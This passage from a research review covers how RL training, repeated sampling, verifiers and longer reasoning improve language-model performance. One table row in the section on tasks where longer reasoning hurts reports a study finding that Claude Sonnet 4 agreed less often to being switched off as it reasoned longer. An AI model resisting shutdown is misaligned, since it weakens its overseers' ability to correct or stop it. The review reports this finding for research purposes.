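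Later work has made the shape of the curve less certain. Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. The two curves are almost identical over a short range, so a straight line over one or two tenfold increases is weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

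Cheng and colleagues also found that the gains do not reliably carry over to other tasks. The two models they tested had trained on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

### Better answers and longer answers

A curve like R1-Zero's combines two gains. After RL, a model gives better answers at the same length and can also make good use of much longer reasoning. An evaluator can separate the two by comparing the model before and after training at a fixed number of tokens.

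For the first generation of reasoning models, Ord found that RL gave a notable improvement when chains of thought stayed the same length, but most of the total gain came from making them about 30 times as long. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to training compute, while the longer reasoning multiplied the compute for every answer by 30. If a laboratory that had used one unit of compute for training and one for inference switched to the full length for every question, its total would rise from 2 units to about 31, and RL would account for only 0.01 units of the increase.

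The second gain depended on both kinds of compute. The model needed RL to use the extra tokens productively, and much of the benefit of RL would have gone unused without them. Khatri and colleagues' runs with a higher length cap fit this account. Training with longer attempts took more RL compute, and the trained model then reached a higher ceiling while writing longer replies.

### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

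Ord's essay also estimates how much RL compute must grow to match a given increase in inference compute. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The training curve was about half as steep, so Ord concluded that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same improvement. In general, increasing RL compute by some factor helps about as much as increasing inference compute by the square root of that factor, so ten times the RL compute matches about three times the inference compute.

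The figure of 10,000 is a fair approximation. Extending o1's training curve in a straight line gives about 4,300, and treating it as the middle of an S-curve gives about 11,000. Ord also checked the slope against a later chart covering the training of both o1 and o3. Accuracy on that chart rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, and the same two methods give about 7,400 and 4,500, respectively.

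The other checks are weaker. Ord notes that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. This fits the rule if each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before. OpenAI had shown a tenfold increase for o3, but Ord assumed one for GPT-5. The newer models may also have had better data or algorithms, in which case RL compute explains less of the drop in token use.

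The rule compares multiples, and the cost of a multiple depends on the starting point. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the two axes on OpenAI's charts probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute. A laboratory can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but far less on a single answer. Ord accepts the point and uses it to explain why RL was good value at first.

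Khatri's curves look very different from OpenAI's. With a B of 1.70, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain over only a 13-fold increase in compute, and then almost stops improving. The two may be consistent if OpenAI's long, shallow line joins many short, steep curves. A laboratory that keeps raising the ceiling, with harder problems, longer attempts or a better base model, can keep improving its models over several tenfold increases in compute. If so, Ord's rule describes all of one company's improvements over time, and a single run with a fixed recipe would do much better than the rule at first and much worse later.

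A common reply to Ord is that laboratories will look for more efficient methods instead of scaling up one inefficient method a millionfold. The change in arithmetic precision is a small example. The exchange rate is best read as a description of RL on mathematics and similar tasks in 2024 and 2025.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

RL can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. DeepSeek's own researchers emphasised this in the *Nature* version of their R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where they wrote of unlocking a potential that the base model already had.

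*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt, the RL-trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

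Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's accuracy on the first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, so average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

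Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Most of those problems had at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning. The researchers also tested distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every k, so the small model's capacity was not the obstacle. The study left open whether much longer RL would change the result.

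ProRL, a longer run that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of tasks and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked. Cheng and colleagues found that RL lowered pass@1024 on most mathematics benchmarks but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

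They also compared the strategies that one model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster binary search. The base model might have used binary search in its next thousand attempts, so this doesn't prove that the strategy was new. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise pass@k just by making rare strategies more common.

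The effects of RL are easier to see in chess, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first on human games and then by RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. RL greatly improved the larger models' success rate on the first attempt. It barely improved their success rate when they had 16 attempts, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute there.

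So Yue and colleagues were right about the typical short RL run on mathematics, but their result does not establish a general limit on RL. The distinction between a new ability and a very rare one also matters less than it might seem to a developer deciding how to spend compute. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts and a reliable verifier. If RL raises the rate to one in three, the model needs only about three attempts, and that saving recurs with every similar problem.

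### Why RL could grow cheaply only once

RL started as a tiny part of training, so laboratories could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost. Khatri and colleagues note that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Leading laboratories rarely publish the split, so rough parity by 2026 is only a reasonable guess.

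The effect on the budget is simple arithmetic. Let pretraining cost 1 unit:

| RL compute, before and after a tenfold increase | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row improves performance about as much as tripling the number of tokens per answer. The first row is well worth it for a company with many users, since it adds 9% to the cost of training and avoids tripling the cost of inference. The third row requires more than five times the training budget for the same benefit. Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which no company could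 afford.

Ord concluded that labs would soon no longer be able to scale RL cheaply. He also believed that pretraining had stalled, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into performance. His judgement about pretraining has not held up, since the loss of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before.

Better pretraining also makes RL more effective. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster as RL compute grew. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size grows as a power of the compute available for RL.

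Shen and colleagues used their chess results to calculate the best share of a training budget to spend on RL. That share rose slowly as the budget grew, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. These are small models trained on a single game, so the percentages may not apply to large language models. If the share does rise that slowly for them, RL compute can grow only a little faster than the total training budget.

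## What many attempts at one question buy

Reinforcement learning raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have it attempt the same question many times. The system then has to identify which attempt is right.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

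pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a question has a small, independent probability p of success, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds, as long as that number is much smaller than 1/p. Returns then diminish. The chance is about 63% with 1/p attempts and about 95% with 3/p.

A fair comparison between a small model and a larger one gives both the same inference compute. If attempts are equally long, a model ten times as large uses ten times the compute per attempt, so the small model gets ten attempts for every one by the large model.

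| Problem | Model | Chance per attempt | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | Small | 0.02 | 100 | 87% |
| Moderately hard | Large | 0.10 | 10 | 65% |
| Very hard | Small | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% |
| Very hard | Large | 0.01 | 10 | 9.6% |

On the moderately hard problem, the large model is five times as likely to succeed per attempt, which isn't enough to make up for using ten times as much compute. On the very hard problem, it is 100 times as likely to succeed, which is more than enough. The large model is the better choice only if its p is higher than the small model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That chance is 0.001 if the small model's p is 0.0001, 0.18 if it is 0.02, and 0.97 if it is 0.30.

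A system that can recognise a right answer can also stop at the first one, which takes 1/p attempts on average. On the moderately hard problem, the small model then needs 50 attempts, while the large model needs 10, which use as much compute as 100 of the small model's. On the very hard problem, the small model needs 10,000 attempts, and the large model needs as much compute as 1,000 of those.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

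In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on five sets of problems, using models of many sizes and up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They note that AlphaCode, an earlier competitive programming system, kept improving with up to a million attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. But repetition didn't help every model. None of the eight Pythia models they tested solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

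They also compared two sizes of Llama 3 at equal inference FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model had the higher pass@k at every budget on two sets of mathematics word problems and one of formal proofs. On CodeContests, the 70-billion-parameter model almost always did better, evidently because its advantage per attempt was large enough to make up for using roughly nine times the compute on each one.

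Over whole benchmarks, the negative logarithm of pass@k often fell roughly as a power of k. Once a model solves most problems, this means each tenfold increase in attempts removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining failures. This is puzzling because the chance of failure on any one problem falls much faster, exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a long tail of very hard problems.

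For example, suppose a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 0.1 for half the problems in a benchmark, 0.01 for a quarter, 0.001 for an eighth, and so on. The model leaves about 65% of the problems unsolved after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase solves nearly all the problems left in one group and many in the next, so the unsolved share roughly halves each time. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts while the average followed a power law. They also proved that the average can follow such a power law only if the number of very hard problems follows one too.

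A model's average success rate is a poor basis for forecasting how many problems it will solve with repeated attempts. Llama 3 8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, would be 96%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that it is actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model helps only a little. Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, so splitting the attempts between them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

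### Choosing which answer to return

A high pass@k means that a right answer is among the attempts, but the user needs one answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selection. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of scaling evidence, argues for separately measuring pass@k, selection accuracy and the accuracy of the returned answer.

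The simplest selection method is a majority vote, in which the system returns the most common final answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

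*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme case from the AIME mathematics competition. In 200 attempts at one problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the right answer (601) once and the wrong answer (1) 124 times. Over the whole exam, voting among 10,000 attempts was no more accurate than voting among 50. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 64.3% to 68.7% and stopped helping at about 10 attempts.

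Polling several models has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that when voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand voters are about as reliable as those of ten independent voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

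In best-of-N selection, a trained verifier scores N attempts and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike a vote, this can find a right answer that appears only once. But more attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer gets a very high score, a weakness that *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect scorer, the loss relative to the best possible choice can grow with N.

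Neither voting nor best-of-N came close to pass@k in Brown and colleagues' experiments. When the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the pass@k of Llama 3 8B on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from voting, best-of-N or a combination of the two was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Exact checkers avoid the problem. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so in formal mathematics pass@k is also the rate at which the system returns a right answer. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected a program that the dataset listed as correct.

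### How a verifier's mistakes limit the gain

When a verifier rejects a right answer, the system can usually make up for it with more attempts. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm, because the system stops and returns it. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer accepted. Iyengar's formula for success then simplifies to

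chance of returning a right answer = (p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k], where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. As k grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the result approaches but can't exceed p/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the quantities this formula needs. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, as the benchmark, its original tests as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests to find out which accepted programs were really correct. On the harder exercises, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct program 13% of the time, and the original tests let through a quarter of its incorrect programs. Treating all the hard exercises as equally hard gives these results:

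| Attempts | At least one right | Returns a right program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 10 | 75% | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 63% | Almost never |

After ten attempts, the system has reached its ceiling of about 37%. A stronger model that solves 40% of these exercises at the first attempt would beat it no matter how many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

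The limit is tightest on very hard problems, where large numbers of attempts also add most to pass@k. If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts 1% of its wrong answers, the verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Pass@1,000 is 63%, but the system returns a right answer only about 9% of the time. A verifier is useful only if its false acceptance rate is well below the model's success rate.

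In many applications, a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts, assuming an undetected bug does four times as much harm as a correct program does good. The best number was five or fewer for all four models, even with free compute. Models solve the easy problems in the first few attempts, so a program accepted later is more likely to be a wrong answer to a hard problem.

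The term "false positive rate" has two meanings in this research, which can seem to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for strong models (1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o). A strong model's failures are often nearly right, so a larger share of them pass, but it has far fewer failures. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the verifier's errors again.

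Even a fairly accurate verifier can waste much of the gain. In a small experiment, Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, took 32 attempts by a one-billion-parameter model at each of 512 school mathematics problems and reversed some of a perfect verifier's verdicts at random:

| Method of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
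| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

When 10% of the verifier's verdicts were reversed, selecting answers with it achieved 57% of the possible gain. With 30% reversed, it did worse than a simple vote. Hou also used the version with 10% reversed as the reward for reinforcement learning, and two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from training with the perfect verifier. Training averages the random errors over many attempts, while selection depends on the verdicts for a single question. An unreliable verifier may be more useful in training than at test time, at least when its errors are random. If they are systematic, training can teach the model to exploit them.

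Repeating the check helps only if the mistakes differ from one check to the next. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote added 4.8 points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from. On a set of 500 MATH problems it added nothing, because the judges often made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool.

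### More attempts or more training data

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the choice between extra samples and extra training data in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The model learns to predict a number from n training examples. For each new question it draws k predictions from a bell curve, and a scorer favours those closest to its own estimate. If the scorer is perfect and the system always picks the top-scoring prediction, the average squared error for large k is approximately

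error ≈ (πσ²/k²) × e^(Δ²/σ²)

where σ is the spread of the predictions and Δ is the distance between their centre and the truth. Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter. But the second factor grows very fast when the model is confidently wrong. With the same spread, a model whose predictions centre 3σ from the truth needs 90 times as many samples as one whose predictions centre on the truth.

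More training data reduces Δ. Once Δ is small compared with σ, extra data barely lowers the error, and extra samples lower it more. Adding samples therefore works better than adding data when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If the scorer's estimate is far from the truth, the error can fall at first and then rise as the number of samples grows.

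This is a model of linear regression, so we can't use it to calculate an exchange rate for language models. But Halder and Pehlevan found the same patterns when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics problems. With a weak judge, there was a best number of attempts. With a strong step-by-step verifier, the error kept falling roughly as a power of k.

### Models that check their own work

Many tasks have no tests or proof checker, so researchers have asked whether a model can verify its own answers. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro make 200 attempts at each question, check every attempt repeatedly, and compare the top-scoring ones head to head. On 15 AIME problems, it solved one with a single attempt, four by voting and eight by self-verification. On 140 reasoning puzzles, it solved 63, 75 and 97 respectively. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 attempts gave the same wrong answer and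 only one was right. The right solution scored 98% in the model's checks, while that wrong answer scored 36%.

Self-verification became more accurate as the number of attempts grew, even though there were more wrong answers to reject. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with clear, rigorous reasoning, which is easier to verify. Comparing attempts also helped, because errors are likely where they disagree.

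This checking takes a lot of compute. The team's scaling experiments used 200 attempts and 50 checks of each, or 10,000 checks per question. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared majority voting with a trained verifier that writes out its reasoning, using Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. When compute was limited, generating more attempts and taking a vote worked better.

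Later methods use the checks more selectively. In *SETS*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models check and correct each attempt before a final vote, which raised accuracy by up to 10.9% over simpler methods. *FineVerify* (2026) applies self-verification to agents that search for answers to difficult research questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones and checks a candidate answer against the evidence for each part. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while majority voting barely improved and best-of-N soon levelled off.

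### Tasks with and without a reliable check

Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared code models of different sizes on equal budgets and found that the better choice depended on whether unit tests were available. With tests to pick out a correct program, several attempts by a smaller model beat one by a larger model by up to 15%. Without tests, ranking the smaller model's programs and choosing the top one gave worse results than a single attempt by the larger model.

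*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows mathematically that more attempts can make a right answer almost certain to appear without making it easier to recognise. Even a weak signal from a verifier can be enough to identify that answer if the signal is right more often than wrong and its errors are independent.

A verifier that works well in one subject may work poorly in another. Iyengar tested a combined score from many weak verifiers on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On the MATH problems, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when AI judges chose. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

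Sometimes it is best not to use the verifier. When a software agent made only one attempt per bug, filtering its patches through an AI verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to submit instead. Iyengar's method chose no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It based these choices on a small set of problems with known answers, which a developer can collect before paying for thousands of attempts.

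## What longer reasoning and more agents buy

Longer reasoning puts the extra compute into a single attempt at a question, so each step can build on the ones before it, whereas separate attempts can't use one another's results. Developers can also add computation inside the network by running some of its layers several times for each token. Another option is to divide a task among several agents, which are models that take actions such as running code and then work from the results.

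### Why written steps help

A language model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is a simple sum or a competition problem. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering, it does about 20,000 times as much computation as it does for one token.

A single pass also limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out. Apertus 70B has 80 layers, and each token passes through them in sequence. The operations within a layer mostly run side by side, so one pass allows only about 80 dependent stages of work. Suppose a puzzle lists 200 moves, and the effect of each move depends on where the last one ended. Unless the puzzle has a shortcut, the model can't follow all 200 moves in one pass. Making each layer wider would add parameters without adding stages.

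Written steps get around this limit. Information in the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so in an 80-layer model, a result computed in layer 70 can affect only the ten layers above it. Once the model writes that result as a token, the token enters the first layer of the next pass, and all 80 layers can use it. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model can also look back at what it has written.

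Longer reasoning also lets the model correct itself. It can write that a step was wrong and start again from an earlier one, though it can't delete tokens. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a model with a 2% error rate per step finished only 13% of the time. If checking repairs four out of five errors, the error rate falls to 0.4%, and the model finishes 67% of the time. Checking every step might double the number of tokens. A system would need about eight separate attempts and a reliable verifier to do as well. RL makes this kind of checking more common when checking leads to more right answers.

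### How accuracy changes with length

The first well-known curve for long reasoning came with o1 in 2024. On OpenAI's chart, which Ord used for his exchange rate, AIME accuracy rose by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute. The line had to flatten soon after it reached 80%, since only 20 points remained.

Evaluators have since extended such curves to much larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath. When a run's text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. Scores on both benchmarks kept improving well past the usual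 budgets, as they did on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Scores on some other benchmarks rose less. AISI found a similar steady rise on narrow cybersecurity tasks, and its models solved about 8% of those tasks only with a larger budget.

Longer reasoning was only part of what changed in these tests. The budgets count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and a model could submit an answer many times. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was right. That feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, so it accounts for some of the gain there. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

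A more controlled experiment varies the length of reasoning and keeps everything else the same. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, had five open models answer questions about images. They cut each chain of thought after every step and added a fixed sentence that made the model answer at once. This gave them the model's answer at each point in its own reasoning, including before it had written anything. The results for one of the models, R1-VL, show how much the benefit depends on the task:

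| Benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |
| MMStar (general image questions) | 54.5% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| VMCBench (multiple-choice image questions) | 70.1% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
| AI2D (understanding diagrams) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.1% |

Reasoning doubled the model's accuracy on MathVerse but added less than a point on AI2D. The last column shows that the model often reached the right answer and then abandoned it, as it did on 15.7% of the MathVerse questions. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, to distinguish it from reasoning that wastes tokens but leaves a right answer unchanged.

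No real system could achieve the scores in the last column, because the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop. Luck may also have inflated the scores. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten stopping points would pick the right one at least once 94% of the time. The researchers respond that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24% against 11%). This suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation, though the questions without options may also have been harder.

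Early stopping cut wasted reasoning by up to half, but harmful overthinking remained about as common because a fixed rule applies whether the model's current answer is right or wrong. The best reasoning length also varies with the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

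Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to find tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In their main experiment, they asked each model to use a small or large reasoning budget and compared the results:

| Task | Effect of a larger reasoning budget |
|---|---|
| Count two objects in a prompt that also contains irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%; o3 stayed fairly steady |
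| Count two objects in a prompt that also contains irrelevant Python code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved |
| Predict a student's grade from facts about daily life | Claude Opus 4's errors grew; several other models showed no clear trend |
| Solve a logic puzzle with many linked clues | Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered; o3 showed no clear trend on most puzzles |
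| Say whether it is content to be switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less often, falling from 60% to 47%; o3 rose from 72% to 76% |

The counting questions were trivial. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, and ask how many fruits you have. In the longer chains of thought, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all.

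Familiar problems could also mislead the models. Some prompts resembled the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms the problem mentioned. Models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. o3's accuracy rose when added distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the grades task, hours of study best predicted the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this. The model had replaced a sensible first guess with a plausible theory as it reasoned longer, and the examples gave it data to check that theory against.

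Gema and colleagues also ran the models without setting a reasoning budget. They collected five replies to each question, ranked them by length and compared the accuracy at each rank. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest. Differences in difficulty can't explain the drop, because each ranking compares replies to the same question. Confusion is probably part of the cause, since a confused model may keep writing and R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget.

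These failures don't occur on all reasoning tasks. The same team found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as reasoning grew longer. Longer reasoning also did little harm on a collection of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Adding parameters and adding reasoning therefore seem to have different weaknesses.

It is unclear how common the problem is in the leading models of 2026. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. In 2026, Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking in text-only reasoning as well, but in open models such as Qwen3. McFadyen and colleagues tested newer commercial models, whose scores generally rose with the budget. But whenever the software gave feedback, the run ended as soon as the model submitted a right answer, so the model had no chance to abandon that answer.

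### Missing knowledge

A model can fail because it lacks a fact or because it can't work out what follows from the facts it has. Reasoning helps mainly with the second problem. For example, a model can work out the day of the week for a date in 1950 by applying rules it knows, but it can't work out who was mayor of a small town that year if its parameters don't store the name. If the model half remembers the name, reasoning may help by bringing up related facts or ruling out candidates, but it may also produce a convincing argument for the wrong name.

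*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning was not effective on questions that depend mainly on knowledge and could lower performance. A larger model or more pretraining can add a missing fact to the parameters, and a search tool can supply it at test time. An evaluator can test whether a model failed from missing knowledge or insufficient reasoning by putting the fact in the prompt. The model lacked knowledge if it then answers correctly, and more reasoning may help if it still fails.

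The gain from longer reasoning, measured in training compute, varies by task. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how large an increase in training compute would have improved a model as much as reasoning did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, this gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. Epoch AI considers its estimates highly uncertain and expects the gain to be close to nothing on some tasks.

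### Scaling beyond the budgets used in training

The useful length of reasoning may also depend on how long a model's attempts were during training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two cases. Suppose a model's attempts during RL never exceeded 100,000 tokens. In the first case, more reasoning improves its answers only up to that length. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, accuracy keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

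One unusually long attempt in training shouldn't change which case applies, because a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N FLOP each. He then proposes two measures of extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope, p, compares the actual improvement beyond N with the improvement that the earlier curve predicts:

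performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

C is the compute used on the task, and f is a curve fitted to the results at budgets up to N. Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 40% there, and the curve predicts 50% at a million tokens. If the model scores 45% at a million, the slope is 0.5. If it still scores 40%, the slope is zero. If its score keeps rising until 2 million tokens and then stops, the ceiling is 20.

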